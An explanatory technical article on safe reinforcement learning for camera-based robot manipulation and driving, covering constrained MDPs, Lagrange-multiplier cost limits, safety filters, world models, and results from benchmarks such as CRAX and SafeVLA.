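# Safe reinforcement learning from camera images for robot manipulation and driving

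## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what do cameras change?

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a controller by trial and error while limiting the harm it does during training, afterwards, or both. Researchers apply it to machines that can break things or hurt people, such as robot arms and cars. They developed most of its methods on control problems where a few measurements, such as position, heading and speed, describe everything that matters. A robot that acts from camera images doesn't have such measurements, which causes most of the difficulty in applying these methods to images.

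The tasks range from a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets off a table without spilling any to a car passing a parked van without hitting a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) set up the first task with a real arm and a bag of Skittles in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A bystander would recognise failure in either task at a glance, but it is much harder to write down in advance which arm movements or approach speeds lead to it.

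### Why reward alone can teach harm

The *policy* is the function that chooses the actions. In this field, it is usually a neural network that takes in the robot's observations and outputs a motor command or a steering angle. After each action, the training program assigns a number called the *reward*. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, such as one lift or one drive, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Training runs the policy many times, estimates the average return, adjusts the network to try to raise that average, and repeats.

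Training increases whatever reward the designer specifies. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 100 for hitting someone. On a 200-metre street, driving at full speed earns 200 points, while slowing beside every parked van earns only 180 before the episode's time runs out. If a pedestrian steps out on one trip in fifty and the fast car always hits them, the fast policy still averages 198 points, more than the slow one. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 for slowing down to score higher. If pedestrians stepped out half as often, it would have to exceed 2,000, so the designer needs to know the odds of an accident before choosing the penalty.

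Published reward functions have had cruder faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 rewarded habits the designers associated with good driving as well as the outcomes they wanted. One penalised lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) still trains its simulated car on a fixed weighted sum of six terms, including forward progress, lane keeping and distance to pedestrians. The weights determine how much closer to a pedestrian the car can get, for each extra metre of progress, without lowering its reward.

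The effect is easy to reproduce in simulation. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated safety tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plotted one episode of a robot moving between goals in an arena with marked hazards. A policy trained on reward alone went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a policy whose training also limited harm went around most of them and reached 31.

### The constrained decision problem

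Keeping the harm out of the reward and counting it separately is the basic move of safe reinforcement learning. The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so that earlier history adds nothing. A CMDP adds a *cost*, a second signal that counts harm at each step, and a *cost budget* $d$. The problem is then

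$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the episodes the policy might produce. In the bag task, $c$ could be 1 whenever a sweet lands on the table and 0 otherwise. Tomilin and colleagues require the inequality to hold from every starting state. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several costs, each with its own budget.

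The formula limits an average, so a policy that spills one sweet in every tenth episode satisfies a budget of 0.1. It also discounts later harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 100 counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start, and one at step 500 for less than 0.01. Many experimenters therefore report the undiscounted total. Tomilin and colleagues do so, and call a policy safe when its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. That budget makes sense for a robot that may brush a marked zone on the floor. For collisions with pedestrians, only a budget close to zero is tolerable, and an average that small is hard to estimate because nearly every episode has a cost of zero. The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes limits on an expected quantity, like this one, from two stricter kinds, limits on a probability and limits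 that must hold in every state.

### Three families of tools

*Cost limits during training* address the CMDP directly. The training program measures reward and cost, and when the policy exceeds its cost limit, the program puts more emphasis on reducing cost, most often through a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on the cost. These methods need no equations of motion, but they do need a way to detect harm at every training step. A simulator can provide this because it holds the exact position of every object. After training, the policy has only its own inputs, so those inputs must contain whatever distinguishes a dangerous situation from a harmless one.

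*Prediction with a model* means computing where an action leads before the robot takes it. The model is three lines of arithmetic for a car moving on a flat plane at constant speed. Nakamura and colleagues use such a car as a test case. Its state is an x-position, a y-position and a heading, it moves at one metre per second, and every twentieth of a second it turns left, turns right or goes straight. A program can use this state to compute every path the car could take over the next second and discard those that hit an obstacle. The method needs a state that determines what happens next and a rule for computing it. Nobody has a convenient version of either for a soft bag with loose sweets inside.

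A *safety filter* checks a policy's actions at run time without changing the policy. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, call it a *shield*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the action when it does not. Some schemes switch to the fallback policy, while others look for the safe action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother motion. The filter works regardless of where an action comes from, so it can check any policy or even a person. Nakamura and colleagues used theirs to correct a human operating a robot arm by remote control.

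The filter depends most on the state because its monitor must evaluate the state at every step while the robot moves. Classical ways of building a monitor, such as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability from control theory, start from an exact state and known equations of motion. A filter can also keep the robot safe but prevent it from doing its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), which repeats the open-bag task, separately counts the trials in which the arm spills nothing because it never lifts the bag.

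### From three numbers to 12,288

The *state* is everything about the world that determines what happens next, and the *observation* is what the sensors measure. The two are nearly the same when an engineer can measure position and heading directly, but they differ when the sensor is a camera.

Size is the more obvious difference. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the input Tomilin and colleagues give their robots, contains 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. Most of them have no bearing on safety. A cloud passing over the sun changes thousands of them without affecting the danger, while a foot appearing under the bumper of a parked van changes only a handful but greatly increases the danger. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision* documentation describes a widely used set of simulated tasks that provide either images or a short vector of measurements, so experimenters can change the input and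 keep the rest of the task the same.

The other difference is that the image may not contain the number that matters at all. This is called *partial observability*, and a decision problem with this property is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. One remedy is memory. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that a policy without access to the state has to base its actions on the history of observations. History helps when the camera captured the relevant thing earlier. In the simulated town of the 2026 driving study, pedestrians leave the picture halfway across the road, and a stop sign visible from far off is out of frame by the time the car reaches the line. A policy that remembers the last few seconds can handle both.

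A robot cannot recover from memory what no image has shown. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a car approaching an obstacle that blocks its view. The hidden state includes a variable that is 1 if a pedestrian is behind the obstacle and 0 if nobody is, along with the pedestrian's position, speed and temperament. The car can at best maintain a probability that somebody is there and choose its speed accordingly.

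On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, struck a nine-year-old who had run out between two stopped vehicles near a school. These facts come from the federal accident investigators' preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which reports minor injuries and does not yet give a cause. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. The federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had been appropriately cautious given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

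Waymo's account covers the time after the child came into view, and the regulator is also asking about the time before. Rough arithmetic suggests that the car's speed in that earlier period matters. A car braking hard (7 metres per second squared) with no delay needs about four metres to stop from 17 mph and about a metre and a half from 10 mph. If a child appears three metres ahead, only the slower car can stop in time, however good the faster car's detector is.

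The danger is also hidden in the bag example, where, as Nakamura and colleagues point out, the robot cannot directly recover the positions of the sweets. By the time a sweet is visible on the table, the failure has already happened. It becomes unavoidable earlier, after a pull so sharp that no movement of the arm can prevent it.

### Learned substitutes for the state

If nobody can write the state down, a network can be trained to construct one. A *world model* is a network trained on recorded experience, usually images paired with the robot's actions, to predict what follows from an action. Its encoder compresses recent observations into a vector, called the *latent state*, and its transition function computes the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. In their simulated tasks, Nakamura and colleagues compress camera images of 49,152 numbers each into a latent state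 of 544 numbers. On the real arm, they use a large pretrained encoder whose latent state has 98,304 numbers, so a latent state is not always small.

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, observe that a learned latent state may omit a variable that the sensors do not measure. A hand-written state can still list that variable, so the controller can keep track of its uncertainty about it. In their test, a robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A safety filter built on a world model that had only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, the filter lifted the pan in time in all 20.

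Many robots that act from images are trained without reinforcement learning. In *imitation learning*, a person demonstrates the task and training adjusts the policy until it assigns high probability to the action the person took, given the same observations. Training uses no reward or cost. A demonstration shows what worked under the conditions in which it was recorded. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations in which the operator lifted a bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing could fall out. The resulting policy copied this grip, and on an unsealed bag it often spilled around 85 per cent of the contents.

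A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a large pretrained network that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the red block in the bowl", to robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-part design: an image encoder, a language model that combines the image features with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the movement. Most VLAs learn robot skills by imitation, so a limit on harm has to be added, either by further training with a cost signal or by a filter at run time.

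### Three demands under one word

Papers in this field use "safe" for at least three different things, and a method can deliver one without the others.

*Safety while learning* concerns the harm done on the way to a good policy. The CMDP inequality applies to the policy that solves the problem, not to the thousands of worse policies tried during training. Harm during training hardly matters in a simulator but can matter a great deal on hardware. Even there, researchers sometimes cause failures deliberately. The 1,300 recordings used for the real-world bag filter include 150 in which the operator spilled the sweets, because the world model needed examples of spilling. Researchers can't collect equivalent data for driving, because that would mean hitting pedestrians.

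*Safety of the finished policy* is how safely the robot behaves once it is deployed. *CRAX* measures this in its main scores and reports violations during training in an appendix. A policy that was safe during training is not necessarily safe afterwards. If it learned behind a filter, it may never have encountered the states the filter kept it out of, and so had no chance to learn to avoid them. *ProSh* (2025), a shielding method for CMDPs, therefore restricts the robot's actions during both training and deployment.

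In the control-theory sense that Wang and colleagues set out, a *guarantee* is a theorem that, from every state in a certain set, some sequence of actions keeps the system inside that set, and out of harm, for as long as it runs. The theorem assumes that the equations of motion are right, and a filter that relies on it must also know the current state. Measuring a low failure rate requires far fewer assumptions but supports a weaker claim about safety. For example, the infrared-equipped filter succeeded in all 20 trials, but a filter that fails 14 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing the same.

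A robot that relies on cameras doesn't know the exact state of its surroundings, and for objects such as bags of sweets it also lacks equations for how they move. Guarantees for learned systems therefore tend to depend partly on a network's accuracy. *ProSh* offers formal guarantees during training that depend on how accurately it has learned to estimate future cost. The paper notes that ordinary Lagrangian methods offer no formal guarantees, either during training or for the final policy. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfect solution of their safety filter's equations would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train the world model and the classifier that recognises a spill.

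## Why are cost limits harder to keep when learning from images?

A cost limit needs only a signal that counts harm during training, so it is an obvious first choice for a robot that acts from camera images. Researchers have tried it on both small simulated robots and large pretrained policies. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and some of the method's problems arise even without camera images.

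### The Lagrange multiplier, step by step

The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into a single score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0 .$$

Here $J_r$ is the policy's average return, $J_c$ its average cost per episode, $d$ the cost budget and $\lambda$ the Lagrange multiplier. Training adjusts the policy to maximize this score and the multiplier to minimize it. A larger multiplier lowers the score when the cost is over budget, because the bracket is then positive, and a smaller one lowers it when the cost is under budget. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price. At $\lambda = 2$, an action that adds one unit of cost improves the score only if it also adds more than 2 points of reward.

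The training program alternates between two steps. It first runs the policy for a batch of episodes and adjusts the network to raise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then compares the batch's mean cost, $\hat{J}_c$, with the budget and changes the multiplier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big).$$

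The multiplier learning rate $\alpha$ controls how much each batch changes the multiplier. The multiplier is kept at or above zero because a negative value would reward the policy for doing harm.

Suppose the budget is 25, the learning rate is 0.05 and the multiplier starts at 0. The policy's mean cost is 45 in the first round, 35 in the second and 15 in the third. The last column of the table is for a variant explained below.

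| Round | Mean cost | Excess over budget | Multiplier afterwards | With a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

After the third round, the cost is 10 units under budget, but the multiplier is still 1.0, the same as when the cost was 45. Training therefore still gives up a point of reward for each unit of cost it removes. If the cost falls to 10 in the fourth round, the multiplier drops to 0.25. The penalty for hazards is then small again, so the cost is likely to rise back over the budget and restart the cycle.

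Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain this swing in terms of control engineering in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Ignoring the floor, the multiplier is its starting value plus $\alpha$ times the sum of all past excesses. In the example, the added amount is 0.05 × (20 + 10 − 10) = 1.0. Engineers call this an integral controller, and such controllers lag because a sum built up over many steps takes time to reverse. A 2020 variant, the PID Lagrangian method, adds one term proportional to the current excess and another for how fast the excess is changing. The last column of the table adds only the proportional term, with the same coefficient of 0.05. The multiplier then rises faster at first and falls as soon as the cost is under budget.

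The PID variant reduces violations but does not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated vehicles without cameras and measured how often the cost exceeded its limit during training. On a task in which a racing car drives to goals, the cost was over the limit 81 per cent of the time with the ordinary multiplier used with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps), and 72 per cent of the time with the PID version. With their own rule, which also estimates outside disturbances and gradually tightens the budget, it was still over the limit 47 per cent of the time. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues found that on every task where either version violated the limit during training, the PID version did so less than the ordinary one, although the two ended up close together.

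A budget of zero causes a different problem. Cost is never negative, so with $d = 0$ the excess is never negative, and the rule can raise the multiplier but never lower it. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this problem in learned controllers for a building's climate. Some episodes began outside the comfortable range, so no policy could reach zero violation, and the multiplier climbed to its cap of 100 in all ten runs. A car has the same problem if it sometimes meets a pedestrian that no camera could have seen. If every policy that moves the car has some expected harm, a budget of zero pushes training towards a car that stays parked.

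### What an average lets through

Suppose the cost is 1 for each step spent inside a hazard, and the budget is a mean cost of 25 per episode. A policy that spends 500 steps in a hazard in 5 of 100 episodes, and none in the other 95, meets the budget exactly, so the multiplier does not change. A policy that spends 25 steps in a hazard in every episode has the same mean cost and gets the same update, even though its exposure is always brief.

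Testing can miss a policy that meets the cost limit on average but far exceeds it in a few episodes. In the 128 test episodes of *CRAX*, a policy with zero cost in 122 episodes and a cost of 500 in the other 6 would average 23.4 and pass. *CRAX* states the limit for every starting state, but this does not prevent the problem, because it uses a single multiplier for all starting states, which enforces the limit only on average across them.

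One solution is to limit *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst share of outcomes, instead of the mean. For the worst 5 per cent, CVaR is 500 for the first policy and 25 for the second. Estimating it takes more data, because only 5 episodes in a batch of 100 count towards it. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) therefore train networks to predict the whole distribution of future cost, and estimate the worst cases from that prediction.

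### The same tasks with and without a camera

These weaknesses exist even when the policy has good measurements. Tomilin and colleagues' benchmark, released in June 2026, tests the same algorithms on images instead. It has eight tasks. In three, a rolling ball collects goals, circles a point, or pushes a block to a target in an arena. In four more, a simulated body has to walk under a speed limit, crouch under a height limit, avoid stepping on marked patches, or keep certain feet off the ground. In the last, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target between flat hazards. Each task has three difficulty levels. Training lasts 500 million steps, and most results average ten runs with different random seeds.

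With measured inputs, the methods can usually keep the cost limit, but some give up much more reward than others to do so. On the easiest block-pushing task, PPO without any constraint earned a reward of 64.5 at a cost of 227.7. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier, cut the cost to 17.6 but earned only 26.6. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy, earned 64.3 at a cost of 24.4. Across all tasks and levels, PPO-Lagrangian stayed under the limit 96 per cent of the time, more often than any other method, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only 2 of 24 cases.

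For the image experiment, Tomilin and colleagues used PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and P3O, a method that raises a penalty on cost for as long as the limit is violated. They trained each method separately on the usual vector of measurements, on images from a camera mounted on the robot, and on images from a camera watching from outside. The image policies received one frame at a time, which a convolutional network reduced to 1,024 features. The researchers shifted the frames at random by a few pixels so that the network would not depend on exact positions.

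On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful from images, including PPO with no constraint. On the other three, the rolling-ball tasks at their easiest level, every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from measurements, and even less from the outside camera. None of them learned to push the block from the outside camera. The results also varied more between runs, and the constrained methods gave up reward without reliably staying under the limit. Tomilin and colleagues describe safe learning from pixels as an open challenge.

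### Losing reward and losing track of cost

The five failures are weak evidence about safety because unconstrained PPO also failed, so there was no competent behaviour for a cost limit to restrain. The failures are probably due in part to information missing from a single frame. The simulated humanoid's measurement vector has 376 numbers, including joint positions, speeds and actuator forces. A still image does not show how fast the body is moving, which is the quantity the speed-limit task constrains.

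Tuning may also account for some of the loss. In a separate test with measured inputs, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip, which limits how much a single update can change the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. The reward of PPO-Lagrangian on the block-pushing task rose from 25 to 81 at almost the same cost. The settings listed for the image runs don't include this change. The failures therefore show that the default settings don't work from images, but other settings might.

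Cost estimation is a separate problem, best examined on the three tasks where agents learned something. Cost enters training at three steps. First, the program adds up the cost of each episode and uses the total to set the multiplier. Second, a separate network, the cost critic, estimates how much future cost follows from each situation, so that training can attribute cost to particular actions. Third, the policy has to recognise those situations itself. Learning from images makes the second and third steps harder, but it doesn't affect the first, because the simulator still counts the harm exactly.

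Suppose a robot repeatedly reaches a gap between two shelves and earns 2 points for going through. One time in ten, a vase stands just inside the gap, out of the camera's view, and going through costs 10 units. A policy that has the vase's position can go through only when the gap is clear, averaging 1.8 points at no cost. A policy that has only the image cannot distinguish the two cases, so its critic's best estimate for going through is always a cost of 1. If the multiplier on cost is below 2, the policy does best by always going through, which averages 2 points at a cost of 1. If the multiplier is above 2, the policy does best by never going through, which earns no points. No multiplier achieves 1.8 points at no cost, even though the total cost is counted correctly. The sudden switch at 2 also makes oscillation worse.

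This mechanism would produce the pattern on the three rolling-ball tasks, less reward and no reliable gain in safety, but a policy that simply sees badly would also earn less. In the published image runs, the policy and the critics share one image network. CRAX also lets an experimenter feed different inputs to the policy and the cost critic, so one could test the explanation by giving the critic exact measurements during training while the policy still uses the camera. If the cost then came under control, poor cost estimates would be the cause, and if not, the policy's own input would be missing the information.

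### Safe SLAC: a cost critic on a learned state

An earlier method, Safe SLAC, addressed the same problem by building a substitute for the missing state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as an extension of the SLAC algorithm. Safe SLAC has three parts.

The first part is a model that compresses the images and actions so far into a latent state of 232 numbers. Hogewind and colleagues trained this state to predict the next image, the next reward and the probability of a cost at the next step. Without the cost target, the latent state could omit a small hazard that hardly changes the image or the reward. The second part is a safety critic, which takes the latent state and an action and estimates the discounted future cost. Training moves each estimate towards the cost just observed plus the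 critic's own estimate for the next step. The third part is the policy, which is trained to raise estimated reward minus $\lambda$ times estimated cost, with a bonus for varied actions.

Hogewind and colleagues first set the cost multiplier from the critic's average prediction, as an earlier method for fully measured states had done. They found the critic so biased that the policies never became safe, and attributed the bias partly to how much of the scene the camera missed. They then switched to the actual total cost of each training episode. For example, with a budget of 25 and a learning rate of 0.05, a true cost of 40 should raise the multiplier by 0.75. If the critic estimates 20, the multiplier falls by 0.25 instead, which weakens the penalty while the robot is violating the limit.

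They tested the method on six simulated tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, with 64 by 64 images and a cost limit of 25. It learned safe behaviour in nearly all of them, often with more reward than LAMBDA, another image-based method that planned for the worst case. On a task with a four-legged robot, the cost ended slightly above the limit until they tripled the multiplier's learning rate, which made the policy safe but lowered its reward. On a task where the robot pushes a box, the policy was safe but earned far less reward than methods with range sensors, because the box filled the camera's view during pushing.

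Each result in the Safe SLAC comparison averaged only three seeds. Tomilin and colleagues later found, on their own tasks with measured inputs, that three seeds leave an uncertainty of about ±40 per cent of the mean, against ±22 per cent for five, so small differences between Safe SLAC and the methods it was compared with may be noise. The 2026 image runs don't show that the approach fails, since they included no method with a learned model and gave the policy no memory. Work on latent states has since moved towards world models, as in SafeDojo, which applies a multiplier to imagined rollouts.

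Safety critics are still biased, and they tend to underestimate cost, which is the dangerous direction. Training steers the policy towards actions with low predicted cost, and the lowest of many noisy predictions is usually too low. If ten actions all truly cost 5 and the predictions are off by up to 2 either way, the chosen action will have a predicted cost of a little over 3. Li, Kooij and Spaan measured this bias on navigation tasks where costs are rare. Predicted cost was too low early in training, and violations followed. They concluded that this underestimation, more than the way the robot explores, was the main bottleneck when costs are rare. Their tasks used range sensors, and learning from images can only add to the error.

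### SafeVLA: a cost limit on a pretrained policy

A large pretrained policy has already learned to see and act before it has to learn a cost limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried cost limits on such a policy in *SafeVLA*, starting from SPOC, a vision-language-action model trained by imitation in simulated houses. SPOC receives a written instruction and two camera images, one facing forward and one showing the arm. It can use up to 100 past steps, and it chooses among 20 actions, such as moving the base 20 centimetres or closing the gripper on an object.

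Their "integrated safety approach" has four steps. The first is to define unsafe behaviour. The second is to find situations that provoke it, using a benchmark they built called Safety-CHORES, which has 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. The third is to train the policy further under a cost limit, and the fourth is to test it on held-out houses, altered lighting and colours, and tasks that cannot be completed. The tasks in Safety-CHORES are finding an object in a house, picking up an object in front of the robot, and fetching an object, which combines the two.

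Five kinds of situation produce cost, and the simulator detects each with a rule:

- *Corners.* The robot collides where most of the nearby floor is out of reach.
- *Blind spots.* The robot hits something that is outside its current view but was visible a few steps earlier.
- *Fragile collections.* The robot disturbs one of a cluster of movable objects.
- *Critical points.* An unstable object moves or falls. To find the unstable ones, the program gives every object a tiny push, notes which ones shift, and puts them all back.
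- *Dangerous equipment.* The robot touches an item on a list that includes gas canisters and saws.

*SafeVLA* assigns every violation a cost of 1, whether the robot nudges a wall or breaks a glass. When a violation is a sequence of events, it assigns the whole cost to the last step. This makes it harder for training to identify the earlier action that caused the accident, and *SafeVLA* leaves better ways of dividing the cost among steps to future work. All five of its rules depend on exact object positions and contacts, so they work only in the simulator. *ShieldVLA* changes how cost enters the training.

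The multiplier starts at 0.001 and has a learning rate of 0.035. Dividing each policy update by $1 + \lambda$ prevents a large multiplier from causing huge steps. On the object-finding task, the cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million of the 15 million training steps. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the mean cost per episode. FLaRe is the strongest baseline that trains on task reward alone.

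| Policy | Find an object | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0%, cost 13.5 | 86.0%, cost 10.3 | 14.0%, cost 14.0 |
| Reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

SafeVLA reports, including in its published conference abstract, an 83.58 per cent cut in cost compared with FLaRe trained without any safety term. This figure is based on the summed costs of three tasks, 10.3 for SafeVLA and 62.8 for FLaRe, so the fetch task dominates it. The reported 3.85 per cent gain in success is relative, with the average rising from about 78 to 81 per cent. Compared with the version of FLaRe that subtracts costs from the reward, SafeVLA cuts the summed cost by about 66 per cent.

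The study set each budget at 20 per cent of the cost that FLaRe had reached. A Lagrangian method that works will land near its budget, so a cost reduction of roughly 80 per cent was to be expected. The more informative result is that success did not fall, whereas the fixed penalty lowered it on two of the three tasks. Variety in the training scenes also mattered. After the same training in simplified one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard, the object-finding policy had a cost of 5.0 instead of 1.9 and a success rate of 64.5 instead of 86.5 per cent.

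A cost limit worked from images here but failed in CRAX. One likely reason is that the policy could already do some of the tasks, so training did not have to teach it vision and behaviour from scratch. Costs were also frequent, initially about a dozen per episode, which gave the cost critic plenty to learn from. The policy also had memory, and the blind-spot rule would be nearly impossible to satisfy without it. No experiment tests these three explanations separately.

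The evidence from a real robot is thin. A pick-up policy ran on a pair of physical arms, but a separate program first converted the camera images into object positions and orientations, so the policy was no longer acting directly from pixels. The paper includes videos of the policy avoiding obstacles but reports no measured cost.

### Is a limit on expected cost only a soft one?

A multiplier penalises an action without forbidding it, so training will favour the action where the reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. Critics conclude that this method can't enforce a limit on anything serious.

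*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a run-time safety check with a cost penalty on simple simulated systems without cameras. In both versions, a learned policy chooses how long a controller can wait before its next update. The run-time check predicts violations and overrides the action, so violations of the hard limit are zero by construction. In the Lagrangian version, the same prediction only adds a cost, with a multiplier and a budget of 0.01. For a quadrotor, the best saved version of the Lagrangian policy violated the hard limit 35 per cent of the time, and the final version 59 per cent. For a pendulum, the final policy violated it 43 per cent of the time, with a spread of 49 points between runs, so the multiplier worked in some runs and failed in others. For a pole balanced on a cart, many of the final policy's episodes ended early in failure, but the average cost did not reflect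 this.

*SafeVLA* provides the best evidence that limiting the average cost can also reduce the worst cases. It reports that no trajectory of its policy had a cost above 10, and that its worst case was a thirty-fifth as severe as FLaRe's. Limiting the mean therefore seems to have shortened the tail as well. However, the plotted distribution probably covers an easier task than fetch, where the mean cost was 8.1, which is unlikely if every episode stayed under 10. The tests on impossible tasks are more persuasive. When given instructions that no policy could carry out, FLaRe had an average cost of 71.7, mostly from repeated collisions, while SafeVLA's average was 2.2. Even so, the constraint covers only the average, so the paper lists risk measures such as CVaR as future work.

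The objection matters more when harm is rare. If a household robot bumps into furniture a dozen times per task, the mean cost is a fair summary, and cutting the bumps to two is a real improvement. Collisions between cars need to be much rarer. In simulated driving, Li, Kooij and Spaan gave each collision, exit from the road or serious traffic violation a cost of 10 and set the limit at 0.01. Ignoring discounting, that allows one such event per thousand episodes, or two in their 2,000 test episodes. Their best policy had 14 at an unsignalled intersection and 103 when overtaking, where the simulator's other cars change lanes instantly and without warning. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all four rival methods had more collisions at the intersection.

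Lowering the limit further would not have helped much, because the policy exceeded it throughout training and the multiplier was already pushing towards less cost. A stricter limit reduces reward even where the policy can meet it. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the cost limit of PPO-Lagrangian from 25 to 15, it lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the limit from 25 to 35.

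## Can a policy learn about danger inside a predictive model?

A cost limit works only after harm has happened, because the multiplier and the cost critic both learn from episodes in which the robot hit something. The policy needs many of these episodes. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports 4,282 for one SafeVLA policy that learned to move a bowl past obstacles on a simulated table. The simulator can reset the table after each collision, but on a real arm any of them could have broken the bowl, the obstacle or the gripper.

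When a policy trains inside a world model, its collisions happen only in a network's predictions and damage nothing. Researchers call this learning in *imagination*. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from planning with a model, in which a program compares candidate actions inside the model while the robot is running. A policy that learned in imagination can act without the model afterwards, but it keeps any bad habits it learned from the model's errors.

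### The training loop

Most versions follow the same steps:

1. The robot acts, and a program records the camera images, actions, rewards and costs.
2. The program trains the world model. It adjusts the network until the latent state predicted from the last state and action matches the one the encoder computes from the actual next image. Small extra networks, called heads, learn to predict the reward and the cost from the latent state.
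3. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy chooses an action, the model computes the next latent state, the policy chooses again, and so on. No new camera image enters.
4. The heads predict a reward and a cost for each imagined step. Critics often estimate what would follow after the last one.
5. The program updates the policy to raise predicted reward minus the multiplier times predicted cost.

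Steps 3 to 5 need no robot, so the program can repeat them as often as the computing budget allows. It can then return to step 1 and record the improved policy.

Training inside a predictive model can greatly reduce the real experience a policy needs. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started from a VLA fine-tuned on very few demonstrations and gave each training method 2,500 recorded attempts per group of tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator raised average success from 40.5 to 44.6 per cent, while training inside a video model built from the same number of attempts raised it to 69.5 per cent. WoVR has no cost signal, so this result concerns only competence. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) includes a cost and tests its method on simulated battles and walking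 robots, without cameras. On most of these tasks, constrained methods with no world model needed at least ten times as many interactions to match its performance.

### One per cent a step

In imagination, the model uses each prediction as the input for the next one. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of making a mistake that matters for safety, such as losing track of a glass behind the gripper. The chance of at least one such mistake in $n$ steps is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 14 per cent for 15 steps, 47 per cent for 64 steps and 91 per cent for 240 steps.

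The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. Jiang and colleagues point out that a video model conditions on its own generated frames, so a small early error makes later ones more likely. On a standard measure of visual difference, their own model's predicted videos differed from recorded ones by 0.047 over 128 frames and 0.091 over 512. The difference also grew with length for the three rival models. Such measures cover the whole picture, so they are a poor guide to whether a predicted gripper touches a glass or clears it by a finger's width.

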